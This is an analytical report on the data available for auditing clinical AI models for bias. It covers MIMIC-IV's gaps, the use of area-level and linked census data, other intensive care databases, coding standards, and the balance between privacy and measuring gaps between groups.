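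Researchers divided patients into two groups on each of eight statistics about their area, including employment, use of food stamps, smoking and distance from an intensive care unit. For five of the eight, the ventilation and weaning models favoured opposite groups. For example, the ventilation model favoured patients from areas with more food stamp use, while the weaning model favoured patients from areas with less.

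These gaps are hard to interpret because the weaning test set had only about 470 patients. The published confidence intervals are also much too narrow. The interval for the ventilation model's AUROC is 0.776 to 0.780, but a test on about 1,000 patients can't be that precise. Moukheiber and colleagues describe a similar method for the intervals around the gaps, so those may be too narrow as well.

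### Why an area average is not a patient's attribute

Moukheiber and colleagues write that the ventilation model favours people who "rarely engage in heavy drinking or smoking". They knew only how common drinking and smoking were where the patients lived, not whether any of the patients drank or smoked. Treating a group's average as a fact about each member is called the *ecological fallacy*.

Comparing areas instead of individual patients can hide a large gap. Suppose poor patients account for 30% of deaths in one area and 10% in another. A model detects 60% of deaths among poor patients and 80% among others, wherever they live. Its sensitivity is then 74% in the first area and 78% in the second. An audit by area would find a gap of 4 points, although the gap between poor patients and others is 20 points.

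An area comparison can also show a gap unrelated to patients' own incomes. If everyone in one area lives far from a clinic, rich and poor residents may both be sicker when they arrive at the hospital. The patients may not be typical of their area either, since an academic hospital may attract unusually ill people from distant suburbs.

Limburg, Rehkopf and colleagues (2025), in *Validating 8 Area-Based Measures of Social Risk for Predicting Health and Mortality*, compared area data with individual data for more than 2.8 million primary care patients. Eight area indices had correlations of 0.11 to 0.33 with patients' own education, poverty and occupation. Even at 0.33, an index accounts for only about 11% of the variation in the individual measure.

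The area indices generally predicted high blood pressure, diabetes and chronic kidney disease better than the individual measures did, but education and poverty predicted death better. Where someone lives may therefore affect health in ways that their income doesn't capture. A researcher can reasonably use an index to study neighbourhoods, but shouldn't call the result a comparison of rich and poor patients.

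The area linked to a patient can also be wrong. *Predicting health-related social needs in Medicaid and Medicare populations using machine learning* excluded 2,814 survey records because the address in the survey was more than a kilometre from the one in the hospital record. People who move often or have no stable home are probably more likely to have an outdated address, so area data may be least accurate for some of the poorest patients.

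### Finding social facts in notes

Clinical notes can contain facts about individual patients that area data can't supply. A doctor may write that a patient sleeps in a shelter, has lost a job or is transgender. Billing codes can also record social problems, but Yang and colleagues say that providers seldom use them.

A researcher can ask a language model whether each note describes the patient as homeless, housed or neither, then compare its answers with those of human readers. This comparison measures the model's reading errors but can't detect homeless patients whose notes never mention homelessness. If staff record homelessness for 60 of 100 homeless patients and the model identifies 90% of those 60, the researcher finds only 54 of the 100.

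Differences in what staff write down can also create a false gap. Suppose a hospital treats 1,000 Black and 1,000 white patients, and 100 in each group are homeless. Staff mention homelessness in the notes of 80 of the homeless Black patients and 50 of the homeless white patients. A model that finds 90% of mentions in both groups would identify 72 homeless Black patients and 45 homeless white patients. Homelessness would appear 60% more common among Black patients, although the true rates are equal.

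The gap could also go the other way. Yang and colleagues note that patients from groups that medicine has mistreated may not want to share sensitive information. Staff are more likely to write about housing when it complicates a discharge, so patients with short stays may have less about it in their notes. A model that identifies gender identity from notes may mostly find patients whose notes mention hormones or surgery, and miss transgender patients who have had neither or never told the staff.

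MIMIC-IV's notes lack their Social History sections, which makes it particularly difficult to identify homeless or unemployed patients from them. A model's accuracy on another hospital's complete notes is therefore a poor guide to how many homeless patients it would find in MIMIC-IV. The remaining mentions of housing or work probably come mostly from cases where they affected the illness or the discharge plan, so the patients identified this way may be sicker than other homeless or unemployed patients.

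The model may also guess a patient's housing status when the note is vague. If it relies on stereotypes, it could infer homelessness more readily for a Black patient than for a white patient with the same note. A researcher can check for this by changing the race stated in the note and comparing the housing status the model extracts.

### Linking patients to the American Community Survey

Linking patients to their own survey answers avoids relying on area averages or incomplete notes. For their individual measures, Limburg and colleagues used the American Community Survey, which asks a sample of US households each year about topics such as income, education and work.

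Udalova, Carey and colleagues (2022), in *Linking Electronic Health Records to the American Community Survey*, tested this for a health system in the southeastern United States. They sampled about 200,000 patients aged 25 to 74 who had made at least two visits between 2016 and 2019. The Census Bureau matched 94% of them to an anonymous personal key, then found survey answers from 2001 to 2017 for 15.5% of those with a key, or about 29,000 people.

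The final share is low because the survey reaches only a small part of the population each year. Matching people to keys works well, and Ouyang and colleagues report a 97.7% match rate for primary care patients nationally. They could find race for most of those patients because they also used the full census, but the census form sent to every household doesn't ask about income.

If Beth Israel matched the southeastern health system's rates, about 32,600 of MIMIC-IV's 223,452 inpatients would have survey answers. They would include roughly 4,200 Black patients but only 70 American Indian or Alaska Native patients. Researchers could compare income groups across all inpatients, but many of the smaller groups would have too few deaths to compare.

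The answers may also be old. Someone who reported a good salary in 2005 could have been poor by a hospital visit in 2018. Education changes less after early adulthood, so an old answer about it is more reliable.

Linked patients may also differ from unlinked patients. *Improving our understanding of the social determinants of mental health* describes a link between English mental health records and the 2011 census. 50.4% of records matched, and the rate was lowest for young adults, ethnic minorities and people in deprived areas. Weighting the matched patients to resemble the full group barely changed estimates of mortality, but estimates for other outcomes could change more.

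Countries with national income registers can link far more patients, because the link doesn't depend on whether a patient answered a survey. In *Occurrence of advance care planning for persons with dementia*, Dutch researchers matched 91.1% of general practice data to national registers that include income.

The main drawback in the United States is restricted access. The hospital must send identifiable records to the Census Bureau for matching, researchers must work in the Bureau's secure system, and the Bureau reviews results before publication. Federal law allows only statistical uses that support the Bureau's own work, so a hospital couldn't use a patient's survey answers to decide on care.

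The U.S. Census Bureau's *Partnership* page describes its continuing work with the University of North Carolina to add social data and correct for bias in studies that use only hospital records. Beth Israel could seek a similar arrangement, but the linked records would have to stay in the Bureau's system, so other researchers couldn't check the results as freely as they can with MIMIC-IV.

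## Other clinical datasets and the questions they can test

Few other datasets record the patient attributes that MIMIC-IV lacks. *Availability of information needed to evaluate algorithmic fairness* (2023), a systematic review, found seven public critical care databases and checked each for 12 attributes, including race, gender identity, language, education and income. MIMIC and SIVEP-Gripe, Brazil's national register of severe respiratory infections, each had seven. The multi-hospital eICU database and a Mexican COVID-19 database each had four, and the other three had only age and sex.

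The review's counts imply that, of the seven datasets, only MIMIC recorded insurance, language and religion, and only SIVEP-Gripe recorded education and occupation. None recorded income or gender identity.

### What the main datasets record

This table lists the source and access terms of the main alternatives. "Owner approval" means the dataset's owners review each proposed study, in addition to the training and signed agreement that MIMIC-IV requires.

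| Dataset | Source | Access |
|---|---|---|
| eICU | 208 US hospitals, 2014–2015 | Same as MIMIC-IV |
| Northwestern ICU | Northwestern, US; first release in 2024 | Same as MIMIC-IV |
| HiRID | Bern, Switzerland, 2008–2016 | Owner approval |
| AmsterdamUMCdb | Amsterdam, Netherlands, 2003–2016 | Application |
| SICdb | Salzburg, Austria, 2013–2021 | Application |
| MIMIC-BR | One Brazilian hospital, three years between 2015 and 2025 | Owner approval |
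| All of Us | US volunteers, since 2017 | Approved institutions, in a secure online system |
| UK Biobank | About 500,000 UK volunteers, recruited 2006–2010 | Approved projects, for a fee |

Their attributes differ much more than their access terms:

| Dataset | Race or ethnicity | Sex or gender | Insurance or language | Income or education | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| eICU | Five groups, or other/unknown | Male, female, other, unknown | Neither | Neither | US region |
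| HiRID, AmsterdamUMCdb, SICdb | None | Male or female | Neither | Neither | None |
| MIMIC-BR | When available | Sex | Neither listed | Neither listed | None |
| All of Us | Detailed self-report | Sex at birth and gender identity | Insurance | Both | Three-digit zip code |
| UK Biobank | Self-report | Sex | Neither | Both | Neighbourhood deprivation |

All of Us and UK Biobank record personal attributes in the most detail because participants answered questions about themselves. But volunteers tend to be healthier than other people, and patients who were unconscious in intensive care could not enroll. So these datasets are better for studying chronic disease than for checking a model that predicts death in the ICU.

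CHoRUS, a US project combining intensive care records from several hospitals, could fill part of this gap. NIH's *CRITICAL* (2022), the abstract of a $1.2 million grant to Northwestern for shared intensive care data, gives a similar reason for building new databases, describing MIMIC as having a "fixed and limited racial, ethnic and geographic profile". The Northwestern database is still at version 0.1.0, so researchers should count its race and insurance entries before planning a study around them.

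Some hospital datasets record social attributes but not race. LKS-CHART's *Baseline Values*, the data dictionary for 20,366 Canadian hospital stays, lists language, religion, marital status and whether the patient lives in Ontario. A researcher could use these data to study language barriers, but not to check whether they affect Black and white patients differently.

Chest X-ray collections also differ in which patient attributes they record. MIMIC's X-rays share patient numbers with MIMIC-IV, so researchers can add all of its attributes. Stanford's CheXpert Plus includes race, ethnicity, insurance type and whether the patient needs an interpreter, while the US government's ChestX-ray14 includes only age and sex. Researchers can therefore audit a model by sex on all three collections, but by race only on the first two.

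### eICU and the value of many hospitals

eICU covers 139,367 patients. Philips, which sells a service that lets staff monitor intensive care patients remotely, supplied the records, and MIT published them. The hospitals are therefore Philips's customers rather than a random sample of US hospitals.

MIT's dictionary page for *patient*, the main eICU table, lists the race options as Asian, Caucasian, African American, Native American, Hispanic, and other or unknown. Tan and colleagues describe these entries as self-reported, but the page specifies only that they come from a picklist. As in MIMIC-IV, race and Hispanic ethnicity share one field.

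A study of many hospitals can find gaps between groups that a study of one hospital can't. Suppose a model detects 80% of deaths at hospital A and 60% at hospital B, whatever the patient's race. If 70% of the white patients who die are at hospital A, but only 30% of the Black patients who die are, the model detects 74% of deaths among white patients and 66% among Black patients. This 8-point gap comes entirely from differences in which hospital patients use, so an audit of either hospital alone would miss it.

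This concern is realistic in eICU because the mix of patients varies widely between hospitals. Among the 12 large hospitals in Tan and colleagues' study, the share of Black patients ranged from under 2% to 52%. Researchers should therefore report gaps both within hospitals and across all of them, because the remedies differ. A gap within hospitals suggests that the model works poorly for some patients, while a gap between hospitals may mean that some hospitals need better data or their own version of the model.

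Even a database this large has few patients from some groups. Asian patients accounted for only 306 of the 33,615 ICU stays at the same 12 hospitals, and for only three at one of them. *Bias in vital signs*, which used only eICU patients with suitable measurements, left out Asian American and Native American patients because it had just 177 and 84 of them, respectively.

*The impact of ethnic background on ICU care and outcome in sepsis* found similar treatment and hospital mortality for all ethnic groups in eICU, before and after adjusting for patients' illnesses and hospital type. Its abstract gives a total of 17,146 patients, but its group sizes add up to 17,949, the figure in its title. The evidence is fairly strong for the 1,852 African American patients but weak for the 146 Native Americans. If a sixth of the Native American patients died, the margin of error on their death rate would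 be about six percentage points.

The study's data include only patients who reached intensive care, so they don't justify its conclusion that unequal outcomes from sepsis are a public health problem rather than a critical care one. If hospitals admitted one group to the ICU later than another, or turned away more of that group's sickest patients, the comparison could miss the difference.

### Running the same analysis on two databases

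A result from one hospital is more convincing if the same analysis produces the same result elsewhere. In *AI/ML Trustworthiness for Medical Predictions*, Karim, Pias and colleagues tested whether adding a patient's gender and race to a model's inputs changes its predictions of death in hospital. They used 48 hours of measurements from each of 21,139 patients in MIMIC-III and 30,680 in eICU.

They trained three types of model on each database: BERT, a language model that read the measurements as text, and two smaller neural networks, an LSTM and a Transformer. They trained each type without demographics, with gender, with race, and with both, and averaged three runs of each version. This table shows the share of deaths the models detected:

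| Model | MIMIC-III, without | MIMIC-III, with | eICU, without | eICU, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 52% | 55% | 49% | 40% |
| LSTM | 62% | 56% | 58% | 62% |
| Transformer | 58% | 52% | 51% | 55% |

Every model's results changed in opposite directions in MIMIC-III and eICU. A researcher might have concluded from MIMIC-III alone that demographics make the LSTM miss more deaths, or from eICU alone that they make it miss fewer.

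The contrast is uncertain because the models may not all have been given the same patient attributes. The LSTM and Transformer figures for eICU come from models given both gender and race. BERT's 40% seems to come from a model given only gender, since no model given both averaged below 48%. The paper doesn't specify which attributes were used for each MIMIC-III figure.

Karim and colleagues also chose a new alarm threshold after each round of training, and the thresholds generally rose when they added demographics. A higher threshold makes a model miss more deaths but raise fewer false alarms. Balanced accuracy, which averages the share of deaths and the share of survivors classified correctly, barely changed. Much of the change in the table may therefore reflect the choice of threshold rather than what the models learned about race or gender.

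The most striking result for a racial group is also the least certain. Adding race lowered the share of deaths detected among Asian patients in MIMIC-III by up to 41.9%, and among Hispanic patients by up to 33.3%. At each group's death rate in MIMIC-III, the test data would have had only about ten deaths among Asian patients and eight among Hispanic patients, so changing the predictions for three or four people could produce drops of this size.

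### When databases measure different things

Moving a model between databases raises another problem, because hospitals record different measurements. In *Early radiology reports and ECG machine measurements*, Ismukhamedova, Bakanova and colleagues (2026) trained a model on MIMIC-IV, using only data from the first six hours, to predict death in hospital within 30 days of entering intensive care. They then tested it, without retraining, on eICU, HiRID and the intensive care patients in MC-MED, a dataset from Stanford's emergency department.

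| Database | Patients tested | Died within 30 days | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-IV | 9,806 | 10.6% | 0.897 |
| HiRID | 33,666 | 6.1% | 0.833 |
| MC-MED | 2,575 | 10.0% | 0.774 |
| eICU | 138,868 | 9.2% | 0.727 |

eICU could supply only 18.4% of the model's inputs, and the researchers had to fill in the rest, so the bottom row doesn't prove that a Boston model works badly for patients elsewhere in the United States. How they filled in the missing values greatly affected the result. When they trained the model with one rule for missing values and tested it with another, its AUROC in eICU fell to 0.594.

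Differences in what hospitals record can mislead anyone comparing racial groups across hospitals. If the hospitals that treat most of the Black patients also record fewer of a model's inputs, the model will work less well for Black patients because of the hospitals' software. *Discovery of data quality issues in electronic health records*, a 2026 review, notes that differences between eICU's hospitals remain visible after standardisation. Researchers should compare how many inputs are missing for each racial group before interpreting a gap in accuracy.

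Ismukhamedova and colleagues audited their model by race in MIMIC-IV but not in eICU. AUROC ranged from 0.878 to 0.914 across the racial groups. On average, the predicted risk was 2.4 percentage points too high for Black patients and 3.0 points too low for patients of other or unknown race, 16.7% of whom died. The test data included about 69 deaths among Black patients. If a tenth of the eICU patients were Black and died at the average rate, an audit there would have covered nearly 1,300 such deaths.

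MIMIC-III is a poor choice for a second test of a result from MIMIC-IV. *BOLD* warns that the two datasets overlap between 2008 and 2012, and that the same person can have a different patient number in each, so researchers can't remove the duplicates by matching numbers. They can drop MIMIC-III or, if they can identify its patients from before 2008, use only those.

### Why most European intensive care data can't test racial bias

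HiRID, AmsterdamUMCdb and SICdb have no race or ethnicity field. This is mainly because hospitals in Switzerland, the Netherlands and Austria generally don't ask patients their race, rather than because the field was removed during de-identification.

European privacy law discourages hospitals from starting to record patients' race or ethnicity. It treats racial and ethnic origin as especially sensitive, along with health and religion, and allows organisations to process it only under specific exceptions, which can include scientific research. The EU's AI Act adds an exception that lets developers of high-risk AI systems use such data when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Neither exception helps researchers whose hospital has not collected the data.

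English hospitals and general practices record ethnicity under similar privacy rules, so law alone doesn't explain the gap. Practice varies by country, and a researcher studying ethnic differences in European care should start with countries that collect the data.

In *Algorithmic fairness audits in intensive care medicine*, van de Sande, van Bommel and colleagues (2022), at a Rotterdam hospital, warned that unfair algorithms could reinforce health disparities. Their examples include a chest X-ray model that missed more disease in Black patients, and racial inequality when hospitals used SOFA scores to allocate intensive care during the pandemic. The Amsterdam database has no race entries, so researchers cannot check it for either pattern and could easily overlook such problems.

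A team at Berlin's Charité hospital has built software that converts seven public intensive care databases, including all three European ones, into a common format with data on almost 350,000 patients. This makes it much easier to test whether a model works equally well for men and women in several countries, but researchers can still test for racial bias only among the American patients.

The closest European substitute for recorded race or ethnicity is country of birth. Dutch national registers include it for residents and their parents, and researchers have linked those registers to patient records. Country of birth would identify many patients with Moroccan or Surinamese parents, but not patients of the same descent who were born in the Netherlands to Dutch-born parents and may face the same discrimination. It also doesn't show how staff perceived a patient.

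### Brazil's new database and other changes in 2026

Brazil offers a better chance of studying race outside the United States. *Medical Information Mart for Intensive Care Brazil (MIMIC-BR)* (Steil, Brandão Lima Vanhoz and colleagues, 2026) describes 30,599 adults who had at least one intensive care stay at Einstein Hospital Israelita. Steil and colleagues released the database in May 2026 and updated it in August. It includes race or ethnicity "when available", but the column for the hospital's original ethnicity codes is empty.

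Brazilian official records use the categories white, Black, yellow, brown and Indigenous. A researcher who repeats an American study with Brazilian data has to decide whether to group brown patients with Black patients, analyze them separately, or do both. The choice could change the result, because "brown" covers many people of mixed ancestry who might choose a different category in Boston.

The first release of MIMIC-BR is also unsuitable for the most common type of audit, because most deaths are almost certainly missing. Its table of deaths has only 46 entries, or 0.15% of patients, compared with a death rate of about 11% among intensive care patients in MIMIC-IV. Studies of testing and treatment are more promising, because the database has more than a million measurements and 850,000 drug records.

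Korea's K-MIMIC, which its makers are designing alongside MIMIC-BR, could eventually allow similar comparisons in Asia. It would be more useful for testing whether a model works in another country than for studying race, because most patients in Korean hospitals are Korean.

PhysioNet's *Resources* page lists two other relevant releases from 2026. One is MIMIC-IV in CLIF, a shared format that more than ten US academic medical centres developed for intensive care records. The other, ELDER-ICU-DB, came out in October and covers older intensive care patients in several countries. If its owners give more detail on ages above 89, it could help test whether models work as well for very old patients as for younger ones, which MIMIC-IV is poorly suited to testing.

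PhysioNet's *2026 News* (2026) reports that growing demand had slowed the site by October, and that in November PhysioNet released a command-line tool for finding and downloading datasets. The tool doesn't shorten the wait for approval. Researchers in some countries are blocked completely. PhysioNet has its own restrictions, and in April 2025 the US National Institutes of Health cut off access to several of its databases, including a national cancer register that Chinese scientists had used, according to Fierce Biotech's *NIH blocks researchers in China, Russia and other countries from multiple databases*.

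### Matching questions to datasets

No single dataset covers all the attributes missing from MIMIC-IV. The table lists the best dataset to start with for each question and the data someone would still have to collect.

| Question | Best starting point | Still to collect |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed race | MIMIC-IV | The same detailed codes at more hospitals |
| Income | All of Us | Income of intensive care patients |
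| Gender identity | All of Us | Gender identity at registration |
| Disability | All of Us | Disability before the current illness |
| Language | MIMIC-IV | English ability and use of interpreters |
| Skin tone | ENCoDE | Bedside measurements of many more patients |
| A second US hospital | eICU | Insurance and language |
| Another country | HiRID for sex and age; MIMIC-BR for race | Deaths and more complete race entries in MIMIC-BR |

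MIMIC-IV already records **detailed race** better than eICU, with 33 codes rather than five groups, but it has too few patients in some of them. At the average rates, about 18 of its 349 Korean inpatients would have died in hospital. Detecting a 10-point gap in sensitivity takes about 165 deaths in that group, even when the comparison group is very large, so a researcher would need roughly nine hospitals like Beth Israel that all recorded Korean patients separately.

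Clinical notes can add some detail on patients' backgrounds. Researchers have published 17,281 sentences from the notes of 12,000 Beth Israel intensive care patients, with human labels for information such as country of origin. The labeled sentences are useful for training software to find such mentions, but the software can't identify the background of a patient whose notes never mention it.

For **income**, researchers can use SIVEP-Gripe to study a narrower question than with All of Us, but in far sicker patients. They could use its education field to test whether patients with little schooling were admitted to intensive care less often than others with the same symptoms. But the register is a public health form rather than a full hospital record, so it has much less information about how ill each patient was.

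Bias by **gender identity** would be hard to test for even with perfect records. eICU's gender field allows "Other", but that could mean a non-binary patient, an intersex patient or a clerk's mistake. Suppose a database the size of eICU identified every transgender patient, and they made up 0.5% of the total. There would be about 700 of them and, at a 9% death rate, about 60 deaths. With so few deaths, a study could detect a very large gap in a model's accuracy, but not a moderate one.

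All of Us asks participants directly about disability, with questions on seeing, hearing, walking and similar activities. A hospital could ask the same questions, but they would have to be about the patient's life before the illness. Almost everyone on a ventilator has trouble walking, so a record of current difficulties would mix these patients with long-term wheelchair users and be useless for studying how staff treat disabled people.

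All of Us is less suitable for studying language, because participants had to enroll in English or Spanish. MIMIC-IV includes patients with 24 named languages, and the most valuable addition would be a record of whether an interpreter was present at each important conversation. Researchers could then test whether interpreters reduce a gap in care, which preferred language alone can't show.

A second hospital can be a poor match even when its data has the right fields. Lett and colleagues' second hospital treated children, for example, so any difference from the Boston adults could be due to age. Röösli and colleagues' test at Stanford was a closer match, because both hospitals treated adults in intensive care. *Systematic Review and Comparison of Publicly Available ICU Data Sets* (Sauer, Dam and colleagues, 2022) is a sensible first guide to choosing among intensive care databases.

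### Rules that will shape future records

Hospital records in the United States tend to follow federal race and ethnicity categories, so changes to those categories affect what researchers can study years later. In March 2024 the Office of Management and Budget replaced the separate questions on race and Hispanic ethnicity with a single question that allows several answers. It also added a category for Middle Eastern or North African people, whom the old standard counted as white, and told agencies to collect data on more detailed groups by default.

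The standard binds only federal agencies, but hospitals often adopt it because they report to those agencies. It would fix some problems in existing records. At the Florida emergency department, for example, staff had to fill in a separate race field for children whose parents chose only "Hispanic". Under the new question, "Hispanic" alone is a complete answer.

Changing the question also creates a break in the data. If a hospital moves its Middle Eastern patients out of the white category in 2027, the white group's death rate could change that year even if no one's health did. Researchers will need to know when each hospital switched, and ideally they would keep the old entry alongside the new one.

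Agencies originally had until March 2029 to comply. In 2025 the government extended the deadline by six months, and officials said they were reviewing the changes. Hospitals therefore have little reason to hurry, and researchers can expect old and new categories to coexist for years.

A separate federal standard, the United States Core Data for Interoperability, lists the information that certified record software must be able to exchange. Version 3, the baseline for 2026, includes disability status, occupation and tribal affiliation. It originally included sexual orientation and gender identity too. After a January 2025 executive order on sex and gender, the government removed both in version 3.1 and stopped requiring software companies to support them.

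Hospitals can still ask patients about gender identity and store the answers. But without a common format, one hospital may record "transgender woman" as a gender, another may put it in a note, and a third may drop it when importing a file from elsewhere. The data were already poor, and the change makes large studies harder.

Even when a standard gives hospital software a field for disability, staff may not ask patients about it. A future version of MIMIC could therefore have a disability column that is mostly blank, and the patients with an entry would probably be those whose disability had already caused a problem during their care.

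### More detail or more privacy

Recording more patient attributes lets researchers measure gaps between groups that the data would otherwise not distinguish, but each added attribute also makes patients easier to identify.

The six attributes in MIMIC-IV (33 race codes, two genders, 73 ages, six insurance types, 25 language categories and four marital statuses) allow about 2.9 million combinations for 223,452 inpatients. Most patients fall into a few common combinations, but a 67-year-old widow who speaks Somali and has Medicaid may well be the only one in the database. If so, someone who knew she had been a patient could find her diagnoses.

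Even if a person's record is unique in a database, an intruder can identify them only by knowing enough about them, having access to the data, and breaking a signed agreement. The risk is still highest for members of small groups, who also have the most to gain from a detailed audit.

Steil and colleagues used three common privacy protections for MIMIC-BR. *K-anonymity* requires at least *k* patients to share each combination of identifying attributes. *L-diversity* requires each of these groups to have several different values of a sensitive fact, such as a diagnosis, so that knowing a patient's group doesn't reveal the fact. *T-closeness* requires the mix of sensitive values in each group to resemble the mix in the whole database.

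These protections can remove the information needed to study bias. MIMIC-IV's 481 American Indian or Alaska Native inpatients would average about ten per combination of gender, insurance and marital status, even without dividing them by age. If each combination had to include at least 20 patients, the database's makers would have to merge most of these patients with other groups or remove some of their details.

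T-closeness is an even bigger problem. Suppose 10% of all patients have a disease but 25% of one ethnic group do. If ethnicity counts as identifying and the disease as sensitive, a strict version of the rule would forbid publishing that group's data unaltered because its disease rate is unusual. Steil and colleagues don't list which attributes they treated as identifying or sensitive, so users of MIMIC-BR should be cautious about concluding that ethnic groups are alike.

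Other databases protect patients by restricting users instead of making records less precise. All of Us keeps its individual records in a secure online system and bars researchers from publishing counts of 20 or fewer. Researchers can therefore analyse small groups but may be unable to publish the results. This rule would have prevented publication of results for several of the 30 intersectional groups in Al Noman and colleagues' audit.

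Hospitals can also keep their records and share only results. The CLIF group studied 94,356 critically ill patients, 30% of them Black, at 33 hospitals by having each health system run the same code on its own data. *Cross-Silo Federated Learning for Predicting Successful Mechanical Ventilation Weaning* uses a related method, *federated learning*, to train a shared model on five databases from four countries without pooling patient records.

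This is probably the best approach for attributes such as gender identity or exact address, where a leak could do serious harm. But it prevents outsiders from looking for errors in the underlying records. Researchers know much of what they do about MIMIC-IV's faults, such as its contradictory race entries and old insurance categories, because thousands of people can open the files.

The makers of a public database could add a less sensitive attribute by releasing another in less detail. Replacing MIMIC-IV's exact ages with five-year bands would cut the number of possible attribute combinations by a factor of almost five, and adding neighbourhood poverty in five levels would bring it back to about the original number. Some models would lose a little accuracy without exact ages, but researchers could compare patients from rich and poor areas in the public files, which they cannot do now.
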